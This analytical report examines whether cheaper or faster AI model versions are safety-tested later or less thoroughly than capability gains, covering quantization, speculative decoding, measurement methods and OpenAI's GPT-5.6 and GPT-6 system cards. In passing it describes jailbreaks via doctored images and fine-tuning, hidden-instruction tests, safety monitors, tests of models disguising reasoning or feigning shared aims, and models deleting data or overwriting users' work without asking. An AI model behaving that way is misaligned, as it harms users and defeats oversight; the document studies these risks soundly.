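# Are changes that make AI models cheaper or faster safety-tested later than gains in capability?

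## What efficiency changes are and what safety tests check

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Training is a large one-off expense, while running the finished model, called inference, costs money every time a user asks a question.

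A capability gain lets a model or system do tasks its predecessor could not, or do the same tasks better. An efficiency change reduces the cost, memory or delay of running a model. Both can alter how a model behaves, so both can require safety tests. Labs usually publish the results in a document called a system card. The two kinds of change could easily be treated differently, because a stronger model gets a launch and a new name, while a cheaper way of running an existing model may only be mentioned in a changelog.

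Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their main example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. The rate ranges from 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, and costs fall fastest just after the first model reaches a given score.

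Only part of that fall comes from changes to models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a slower fall, 5- to 10-fold a year, from April 2024 to November 2025. They attributed it to more competition between sellers, cheaper hardware, and better algorithms, with the algorithms accounting for about 3-fold a year. A seller that cuts its profit margin hasn't changed anything a safety test could detect. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the strongest models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, which gives labs a reason to sell cheaper models alongside them.

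The o3 example also shows that the line between the two reasons can be hard to draw. OpenAI achieved the 725-fold cost reduction by building another model, not by making o3 itself cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines the two terms for the case of AI doing AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is the output per unit of computing on tasks it already performs. Real releases are harder to classify, because a small model may be an efficiency change compared with this year's flagship and a capability gain compared with last year's. Efficiency gains carry risks too. In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI research could speed itself up without limit, efficiency was the tighter constraint 80% of the time, so faster progress on cost would do more to bring about such a speed-up.

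### Three kinds of efficiency change

Labs commonly release models in families, with a flagship that is the strongest and cheaper versions that are smaller or faster. Developers make many of the cheaper versions by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model learns to imitate the large one's answers, but it has its own, smaller set of weights and is not guaranteed to match the large model on questions unlike the training examples, so for testing purposes it is a new model.

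**Compressed weights.** Here the developer, or somebody else, takes a finished model and stores it more roughly. The usual method is quantization, which means using fewer bits for each weight. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, set out the standard arithmetic. Take a group of weights and find the largest magnitude in it, say 0.70. A common 4-bit scheme allows the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the step between neighbouring values is

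0.70 ÷ (2³ − 1) = 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1.

To store a weight, it is divided by the step and rounded to a whole number, which is multiplied by the step again when the model runs. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 gives 1.37, which rounds to 1 and comes back as 0.1, about a quarter smaller than the original. A weight of 0.04 rounds to zero. With 8 bits, the step would be 0.70 ÷ 127, or about 0.0055, and 0.137 would come back as roughly 0.138.

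The step size depends on the largest weight in the group, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for every weight in it. If one weight in the example were 7.0, the step would be 1.0 and 0.137 would round to zero. Engineers therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own step size. Marie and Fujita give 128 weights as a typical group size, and *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) uses 64.

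Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory. The documentation of Mistral AI, a French developer, gives a rule of thumb for the memory needed, which is the number of parameters (in effect, weights) times the bytes for each. Seventy billion weights take about 140 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At 4 bits they take about 35 GB, plus about 1 GB for the steps. *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026) describes a medical model of this size running on one 40 GB graphics card, with just under 4 GB to spare. Files in circulation are often somewhat larger. Debian's copy of the manual for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, lists a popular "4-bit" file of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 43.1 GB, or nearly five bits per weight.

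A build is one runnable version of a model, with its weights at a stated precision and in a stated file format. Two 4-bit builds of the same model can round the weights differently. Some methods run sample text through the model to find which weights matter most, then preserve those more accurately. Marie and Fujita compared four methods and found that one held up well on an 8-billion-parameter model but was the worst choice at 70 billion. A test of one 4-bit build is therefore weaker evidence about another than their shared label suggests.

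Pruning, the other way to compress a model, removes network connections that seem to contribute little (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). It also leaves an approximation of the original.

Compression also differs from distillation in who does it. Anyone can download, alter and republish the weights of an open-weight model. A person or firm that alters a model someone else developed is called a downstream modifier. Quantizing a finished model takes very little computation, which matters legally because some AI laws place duties on a developer only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation).

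**The same weights, served differently.** A provider can also leave the weights alone and run them more cleverly. The most basic trick is caching. To write each new token, a model needs certain intermediate results for all the earlier ones, and a cache keeps those results so that the computer need not work them out again. The answer does not change. (Some providers quantize the cache as well, to save memory, and then it can.)

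Speculative decoding is a less obvious case, and the best example of a speed-up with a proof that the output distribution stays the same. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass. If the draft model's probability for a token, q, is no larger than the large model's, p, the system keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability p/q. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from those to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did.

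Suppose the next token begins either a refusal or a harmful answer, and the large model would refuse 90% of the time but the draft model only 50%. The system keeps every refusal the draft model proposes, which accounts for 50% of cases. It keeps a proposed harmful answer one time in five (0.1 ÷ 0.5), so 10% of cases end in harmful answers and the remaining 40% become refusals. The total is 90% refusals, exactly the large model's rate, and it stays the same however often the draft model proposes harmful answers. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times.

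They also described a faster variant that gives up the guarantee by using a "lenience" setting to loosen the check. At a lenience of 0.5, a token may appear up to twice as often as the large model would produce it, and the harmful answer in the example goes from 10% to 20%. On a translation task, this raised the speed-up from 2.5 to 3.1 times. A customer who knows only that a provider uses speculative decoding does not know which variant is running. Even the strict variant is exact only up to the hardware's rounding errors, according to *Speculative Decoding*, a documentation page for vLLM, a program that many providers use to serve models. The same qualification applies to moving a model to faster chips.

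Lowering reasoning effort is also an efficiency change. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider or user can save money by making them write less of it. This is plainly lossy because it changes the answers, even though the weights stay the same.

### What the tests look for

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers might ask it troubleshooting questions from a virology laboratory, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do. Testers might send it several hundred harmful requests and count the refusals, or ask it ambiguous questions about social groups and count the stereotyped answers. The remaining tests check external safeguards, which are the filters and monitors that a provider runs around the model. In these, testers try to get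 a forbidden request or answer past the filter.

An efficiency change need not touch all of these. The table gives the effects one could reasonably expect before running any test.

| Change | Capability evaluations | Behaviour evaluations | External safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, smaller model | Usually below its flagship, sometimes above older flagships | Could move either way | Filters tuned on the flagship's answers may fit worse |
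| Quantization or pruning | Usually the same or a little lower | Could move either way | Unchanged with the same provider; gone if users run their own copy |
| Caching, strict speculative decoding, faster chips | No change per attempt, more attempts for the money | No change beyond rounding | No change |
| Lenient speculative decoding, lower reasoning effort | Usually lower | Could move either way | With less reasoning, a monitor has less to read |

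A lab's best excuse for testing less applies to the capability column. If the flagship could not do something dangerous, a weaker model from the same family probably cannot either. This is a decent argument, but it assumes that only a single attempt matters. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred tries, and the user can tell when it has succeeded, ten tries give about a 10% chance of at least one success. If the price falls 13-fold, the same money buys 130 tries, which raise the chance to about 73%. The user can then do more, even though the model is no more capable. Compression can have a similar effect by letting more people run the model, since far more people own one large graphics card than own four.

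No such ceiling exists for behaviour. A less capable model is not necessarily more likely to refuse, and a refusal can depend on a small difference in probability between two opening words, which rounding could reverse. Compression can also cause damage that doesn't show up in an average. Marie and Fujita found that 4-bit quantization barely affected translation between English and French or Japanese, but did the most damage to translation for languages with little training data. Their results don't show whether refusing an unusual harmful request is similarly vulnerable or robust.

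### Three claims inside one question

People who say that cheaper versions get less safety testing may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

People who say that efficiency changes are safety-tested later may be making a claim about dates. The testing lag is the time from the day a version becomes available to the day someone publishes a safety test of it. If a lab starts selling a cheaper version of a model on the first of the month and publishes that version's system card on the twenty-second, the lag is three weeks.

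People who say that cheaper or faster models are safety-tested later may mean that they are tested less thoroughly. That complaint could hold even if a lab published its results on launch day, for example if it ran forty tests on its flagship model but only four on the cheaper or faster version.

Or they may mean that the results are inherited, with the lab assuming that a test of one model or build holds for another that nobody tested. Inheritance is the hardest of the three to spot from outside, because a page for a quantized build that reprints the original's scores makes it look as if the build was tested promptly and fully, even though none of the scores were measured on it.

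Each claim also compares efficiency changes with gains in capability. If labs release stronger models before their safety results just as often, then late results for cheaper models don't show that labs neglect efficiency changes in particular.

Reusing the original model's safety results is sometimes reasonable. Strict speculative decoding provably leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so rerunning every test would mostly check that the engineers had implemented it correctly. That check is worth doing, but it is a much smaller job. No such proof exists for a model distilled from a flagship, so a lab that relies on the flagship's results should explain to its readers why they still apply. Quantized models fall in between. They are designed to approximate the original, but only testing can show how close they are in the behaviour that safety tests measure.

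## How to measure whether a test came later

The hard part of measuring a testing lag is deciding what counts as a version, what counts as a test of it, and which releases to compare. After that, the lag is just the time between the version's release and its test.

### Starting and stopping the clock

For a model that a developer sells as an online service, the delay before a safety test should be counted from the day the developer opens access. For an open-weight model, the best evidence of the release date is usually the date its download page was created. *Small models, big threats* (2026) collected these dates automatically and checked some by hand against the announcements of Llama, Mistral and Phi-2. It also warns that a developer may revise a model between creation and evaluation, in which case the version tested is not the one people first downloaded. A revised file therefore needs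 a separate entry with its own start date.

The lag ends when the earliest public account of a test appears, whether that is a system card, a blog post or a preprint (a paper posted without waiting for peer review). If the version and the test appear on the same day, the lag counts as zero, because few sources record the hour. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, treated same-day events similarly when checking whether papers came out after a newer model had replaced the one they evaluated.

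A search for safety tests has to cover sources published after launch as well as the launch documents. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gathered 248 sources that reported results on bias, privacy and similar matters after a model's release. In 37 of them, developers reported results on their own models, which someone who read only the system cards would have missed.

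Publication dates tend to overstate how late the testing was, since a team may finish a test months before publishing it. In an audit of 40 publications, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that the newest model was a median of 395 days old in journal articles and 56 days old in preprints. Peer review accounts for only part of such delays. Gabashvili found that for 81% of journal articles published after a newer model was available, that model already existed when the journal received the manuscript. Some of the time before submission may also have passed before the researchers started work.

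Tests are run before their results are published, so the publication lag is an upper limit on the delay before testing. The lag is still worth measuring because users can't act on unpublished results. It distorts the comparison between the two kinds of change only if their test results are published by different routes. For example, labs might report on their flagship models in system cards at launch, while academics test the quantized versions and publish in journals. The tests of the quantized versions could then look almost a year late even if both groups ran their tests in the same week. Comparing lab reports with lab reports and preprints with preprints avoids this distortion.

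### Direct, inherited or untested

Each version gets one of three codes. A version is **tested directly** if a publication identifies that version and reports a safety test run on it. It is **inherited** if its developer or publisher relies on a test of another model or build. Every other version is coded **untested**. Capability and behaviour evaluations need separate codes, since a lab may run refusal tests on a cheaper model but rely on the flagship model's results for virology.

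A result inherited from the flagship model does not count as a test of the new version when measuring the lag. If it did, a lab could achieve a lag of zero for any version by adding a sentence to the flagship's system card. Recording the reason for the inheritance is still useful, because strict speculative decoding justifies it far better than a general similarity between the models does.

Many publications don't identify the model precisely enough to code strictly. Only 7 of the 40 in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* gave a dated snapshot of the model or something equally precise. If a paper gives only a general name and just one version was available under that name, the test can count as direct. If several versions were available, it is safer to code them all as inherited.

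### Versions that nobody has tested

If an average lag covers only tested models, a lab can look better by testing less. Suppose a lab tests one cheap model 5 days after release and another after 35 days, for an average lag of 20 days. If it had never tested the second model, the average would fall to 5 days. The measure must therefore count untested models too, even though they have no lag to average.

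The simplest way to keep them is to report the share of versions with a direct test by fixed deadlines, say on launch day and after 30, 90 and 365 days. Versions too new to have reached a deadline need some care, because nobody yet knows whether they will meet it. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their standard solution (the Kaplan–Meier estimate) works here too. On each day when a test appears, it multiplies the share still untested by

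1 − (versions first tested that day ÷ versions still untested and under observation).

In an example with ten versions, five were tested on launch day and one on day 30. Three older versions are still untested, as is one released only 20 days ago. The untested share after launch day is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. The newest version hasn't reached day 30, so the calculation for that day includes only the other four versions not tested at launch. One of them is tested that day, which lowers the untested share to 50% × (1 − 1/4) = 37.5%. This calculation assumes that labs will treat the newest version much like the older ones.

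The count also has to start from a list of model versions. Most studies of evaluation lag start from a list of papers, as Gabashvili did with 1,845 publications, so they miss any model that nobody evaluated. Starting from papers can also raise the average lag when researchers haven't changed what they do, because a model family that gets no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter they keep using it. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the mean lag would have reached 10.9 quarters by mid-2026 if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of families, compared with the 6.1 quarters observed. Counting only the first test of each version avoids this second problem.

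### Releases that are both cheaper and more capable

Many releases cost less than an earlier model and also do more, and the result can depend on how these are classified. A workable rule is to compare each new version with the most capable model its developer had already released. A version that scores higher counts as a capability gain, whatever it costs. A version that scores the same or lower and is cheaper or faster to run counts as an efficiency change. If scores move in different directions, for example up in coding and down in biology, the classification can differ by subject.

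The comparison is with the strongest earlier model because a lab can argue that "our stronger model could not do this either" only if it has a stronger model. Under this rule, a small model that beats last year's small model but not last year's flagship is an efficiency change. It would be a capability gain if each model were compared with its predecessor at the same price.

A release labelled a capability gain should also be labelled "mixed" if the new model is cheaper than the earlier one, so that researchers can rerun the analysis with the mixed cases counted as efficiency changes. In an invented example with six releases, two are plain capability gains with lags of 0 and 20 days, two are plain efficiency changes with lags of 30 and 50 days, and two are mixed with lags of 70 and 90 days.

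| Treatment of the mixed releases | Mean lag, capability gains | Mean lag, efficiency changes | Which comes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as capability gains | 45 days | 40 days | Capability gains, by 5 days |
| Leave out | 10 days | 40 days | Efficiency changes, by 30 days |
| Count as efficiency changes | 10 days | 60 days | Efficiency changes, by 50 days |

The same six releases can support either answer, depending on the rule used. A finding that holds under all three rules is therefore much more reliable than one that holds under only one.

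Cut-offs cause similar trouble in real data. *Frontier Lag* (2026) counted two models as siblings only if they were released within 90 days of each other, and GPT-4 missed the window by one day. The study found about 4,000 papers that evaluated a model when a stronger sibling was already out. Pairs such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o made up much of the sample. Those papers are not specifically safety tests, but if safety researchers have the same habit, outside researchers may often test the cheaper sibling first, contrary to the complaint that efficiency changes are tested later. So it is worth recording who ran each test as well as when.

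### A worked example from the research literature

The history of quantization is a small test case. Each entry is a technique, so the delay is the time from the technique's first appearance to the first safety test of any model that used it.

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, August 2022) introduced a method that does more than 99.9% of a model's multiplications in 8 bits and handles the outliers in 16. GPTQ followed in October 2022 and AWQ in June 2023, and both are widely used for 4-bit weights. GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, came out in August 2023. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), the work that introduced GPTQ and AWQ focused mainly on accuracy and similar general measures.

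Other researchers ran safety tests later. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) lists a 2024 bias test of a Qwen model compressed with LLM.int8() and a 2024 study by Belkhiter and colleagues that tested GPTQ and AWQ models with harmful requests. The date for AWQ is firmer, because *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) tested AWQ models on ethics questions in February 2024. *MobileAIBench* (2024) published trust and safety scores for quantized models in June 2024, but these count as a test of GGUF only if the models were GGUF files.

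For comparison, here are two changes that let models do more. LLaVA, an open-weight model that can read images, appeared in April 2023. That June, in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues showed that a doctored image could make models of this kind comply with harmful requests. In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo (train it further on their own data). By October, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had found that a small amount of such training could make the model stop refusing harmful requests.

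| Change | First available | Earliest safety test identified | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | August 2022 | Bias test, 2024 | 17–28 |
| GPTQ | October 2022 | Harmful requests, 2024 | 15–26 |
| AWQ | June 2023 | Ethics questions, February 2024 | 8 |
| GGUF | August 2023 | None confirmed; possibly June 2024 | 10, if confirmed |
| Image input (LLaVA) | April 2023 | Doctored images, June 2023 | 2 |
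| Fine-tuning by users (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | August 2023 | Loss of refusals, October 2023 | 2 |

The ranges cover tests for which only the year is certain. An overlooked earlier test would shorten any of these lags.

At face value, researchers took at least four times as long to test the efficiency changes as the capability gains, but this isn't strong evidence. Leaving out GGUF, there are only five lags, and the two for capability gains would be the shortest one time in ten by chance. The cases also aren't independent, since Xiangyu Qi led both of the tests that came soonest. And image input and fine-tuning are natural examples to pick partly because the safety papers about them became well known.

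The starting dates matter even more. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3 in December 2021. Measured from then to the same test, the lag for fine-tuning is 22 months, about as long as for the older quantization methods. LLM.int8() and GPTQ came out before ChatGPT, when few open-weight models had been trained to refuse requests, so there was little refusal behaviour for quantization to damage.

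Some researchers tested compressed models for bias much earlier. In October 2020, 22 months before LLM.int8(), *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) reported that pruning and quantization concentrate errors on a small subset of examples and can amplify existing bias there. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) credits Hooker's work with starting this line of research. However, *Prune Responsibly* (September 2020) described it as uncommon for researchers introducing a new pruning method to test it for fairness.

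If Hooker and colleagues' paper counts as the first safety test of quantization, the lag for all four quantization entries is negative. Under the coding rules it is an inherited result, and only a distantly related one, because they studied image classifiers, which have no refusal behaviour for quantization to weaken. Al Hakim and colleagues also cite two 2023 studies of bias in quantized encoder models, an older type of language model used mainly to analyse text. If those count as tests of LLM.int8(), its lag falls to between 5 and 16 months. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that safety tests of particular quantization methods came late, but not strong evidence that they came later than tests of capability gains in general.

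### Whether the lab released the version it tested

The results a lab publishes on launch day can come from tests on a slightly different version of the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting evaluations in which authors say whether they tested a version other than the released one, and give a timeline from running the tests to publishing the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, already records something similar. In a survey, the institute asks each company whether the flagship model it released was the same version that went through the final round of safety evaluations. A company can answer that it was, that it differed and the model's documentation describes all the changes, or that it differed and some changes are not described. The summer 2026 edition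 uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute also recorded this information in its winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Same version (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Same version (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | Same version (GPT-5) | Same version (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | Not recorded (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Changed after testing, changes described (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
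| Meta | Not recorded (Llama 4) | Same version (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | Same version (Grok 4) | Not recorded (Grok 4.1) |
| Z.ai | Same version (GLM-4.6) | Same version (GLM-5) |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not recorded |

"Changes described" is a generous mark for Google. The company told the survey that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" after testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and that the model's own card did not mention them. Google pointed to a fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro, the last model it regarded as a new flagship under its safety framework. The survey appendix also prints Google's answer, including the reference to 3.1 Pro, in OpenAI's column. This contradicts the grading sheet and is probably a copying error. Z.ai gets the same mark as Anthropic, although the Future of Life Institute found no details of GLM-5's safety evaluations,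 so a matching version doesn't show how much testing took place.

The index grades only flagship models, so it can't show whether labs are more careless with cheaper ones. It does include a case of inherited safety results on the flagship side of the comparison. Under a strict reading of the coding rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were inherited, though from a very closely related model.

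## How labs test their cheaper models

Each of the largest labs states in its safety policy when it will run a full set of capability evaluations. Google itself decided that Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't need its own full round of tests, and relied on an older report instead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI released version 2 of the framework in April 2025 and still relies on it in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a level whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Its examples include distilled models and small updates, but only those whose capability has risen unexpectedly.

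Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used numerical triggers until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic ran quick tests on a new model to decide whether it needed a comprehensive assessment. One trigger was a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last such assessment, and the other was six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a model that gets twice as much out of each FLOP counts as having twice the training compute. An efficient small model could therefore trigger an assessment, but one distilled from a flagship that Anthropic had already assessed would have to surpass that flagship by a wide margin.

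In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 Google replaced those intervals with a commitment to test its most powerful models regularly.

None of these triggers depends on price, speed or size. A cheaper model gets a full evaluation if its developer thinks it may be more dangerous. The three policies deal with severe harm, so each lab can decide how many refusal or bias tests to run on a small model.

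### One card for three GPT-5.6 models

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of the flagship GPT-5.6 model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, on 26 June 2026. Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the three. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. It published a preview card the same day and the full card on 9 July for the general release. The lag between release and card was therefore zero for all three models.

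Most of the behaviour evaluations cover all three models. OpenAI sent each one difficult requests from real conversations, forbidden requests that combined text and images, and tool outputs with hidden instructions. It also held long simulated conversations with each model about mental health and self-harm. All three took the main hacking benchmarks and the four biology tests for the High level.

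OpenAI ran one of the more informative behaviour tests, a deployment simulation, on Sol alone. The simulation takes past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, has the new model write a new final reply, and counts the replies that break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would violate its harassment policy. The tests with difficult requests can't produce such a rate, because OpenAI chose the prompts for being hard. The card therefore has no estimate of how often Terra and Luna would break the rules in ordinary use. A second simulation replayed coding work inside OpenAI and found that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, were more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. The card has no matching result for Terra or Luna.

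Outside testing also focused on the flagship, Sol. Five groups reported on it, and none of them reported on Terra or Luna. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested two pre-release versions of Sol and one with its refusals removed, and recorded the highest scores so far on several expert-level biology tests. The other four groups were the security firm Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research.

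Cyberattack testing is the clearest case of OpenAI applying a larger model's result to smaller ones. A model is rated Critical for cyberattack if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. To rule this out, OpenAI had Sol attack widely used, well-protected software in campaigns that lasted several days. Sol found promising flaws and gained partial control in some cases, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI then applied the finding to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on easier tests, such as its internal set of hacking puzzles. Sol solved 96.7% of the puzzles, Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The inference is reasonable, since the models ranked in the same order on a separate benchmark of turning known flaws into working exploits.

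In the biology section, OpenAI concluded that none of the three models needed to be treated as Critical after finding that no score on three design tests passed its threshold. But the results tables for those tests show only Sol among the new models. OpenAI gave a reason for extending its cybersecurity finding, but not this one.

On the tests that all three models took, the cheaper ones are sometimes worse and sometimes better.

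| GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 (higher is better) | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids overwriting the user's changes | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoids overwriting and completes the task | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Safe replies, extremism | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Safe replies, gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Safe replies, long simulated talks about self-harm | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Resists instructions hidden in search and function results | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |

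Terra scored higher than Sol in seven of OpenAI's eight categories of difficult requests, and Luna did in six. Many of the gaps are tiny. The extremism scores are consistent with a test of only 53 prompts, which would mean Sol gave one more unsafe reply than either Terra or Luna. The gore scores are consistent with a test of 65 prompts, and Luna's deficit would then be eight replies, or about one and a half standard errors, which chance could also explain. The overwriting result deserves more attention, because the scores fall steadily with model size and overwriting can destroy someone's work.

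### Luna's thinner safeguards

OpenAI rated all three models High in biology and in cybersecurity, the first time it had given that rating to the smaller members of a family. But only Sol and Terra run with activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal computations as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. Luna relies on an updated version of an older filter that flags conversations by topic, and on a reasoning model that reviews the flagged conversations.

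OpenAI says it tailors the safeguards to each model's capabilities, which is reasonable if Luna is less useful to an attacker. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, but it doesn't break these results down by model, so they don't show how much protection Luna's users lose.

The gap matters more because Luna is the default model for free users. OpenAI made that change on 6 August, with unlimited text chats, according to its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). This was a new version of Luna, and OpenAI published a separate card for the August versions, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the same day. The card distinguishes them by month from the July versions, which stayed in use in OpenAI's coding and work products. Two different models called GPT-5.6 Luna were therefore in service for a while, each with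 its own card.

### Dating the GPT-6 releases

OpenAI released new models or versions every few weeks in autumn 2026, so it's easy to match a model with the wrong system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. The model's release began the same day and reached businesses first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Astra was OpenAI's new flagship and its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

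GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on 22 September, with the name Sol now used for a cheaper model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes both as faster, more affordable models trained with methods similar to Astra's. OpenAI added their safety results to Astra's card on the day of release. On 7 October, it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). That card covers an update, so the 15 days between the release and the card do not represent a lag in safety reporting. With the update, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT users generally, giving Sol to paying subscribers and Luna to users of the free and Go plans, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

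It is harder to tell whether OpenAI safety-tested GPT-6.1 Sol. *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, dates the model's release to 29 September. The Astra card's change log has an entry for that day, but it concerns "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI gives some updates their own card, so the lack of an entry for GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't show that it went untested.

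OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, the day the model launched. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, reported that the launch focused on speed and a halved price. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, the model matches GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional computer tasks at a tenth of the price per token. The safety results are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose contents list has separate entries for refusals, users under 18, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), hidden instructions and obeying restrictions.

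| Version | First available, 2026 | Safety results published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | 26 June (preview) | 26 June, fuller card 9 July | 0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna (August versions) | 6 August | 6 August | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September (businesses first) | 3 September | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Sol, Luna | 22 September | 22 September | 0 days |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | Not established | Unknown |
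| GPT-6 Sol, Luna (October versions) | 7 October | 7 October | 0 days |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | 26 October | 0 days |

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again covers both the flagship model, Astra, and the cheaper one, Sol. On dates alone, OpenAI's record in 2026 gives little support to the claim that cheaper models are safety-tested later. GPT-6 Sol's results appeared 19 days after Astra's, but the model itself was also released 19 days later.

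### What the cheaper GPT-6 models skipped

The complaint that cheaper models get fewer tests is much better supported. OpenAI's original Astra card of 3 September includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, tests of misbehaviour in realistic workplaces, and a study of whether Astra reasons about how it is being graded or only pretends to share its developers' aims. The section OpenAI added for Sol and Luna includes no equivalent of any of these, although it does record how often Sol showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

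The table sets the coverage of the July card beside that of the September section.

| Results reported, or safeguard in place | GPT-5.6 Sol (flagship) | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, images, hidden instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology tests for High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology tests for Critical | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
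| Simulation on past traffic | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to disguise its reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside evaluations | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Activation classifiers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Testing of OpenAI's mid-range model has expanded somewhat. In September, OpenAI ran a simulation for GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 internal coding tasks and found 36% fewer serious problems than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing of Luna has not expanded. The bottom row is based on OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 versions.

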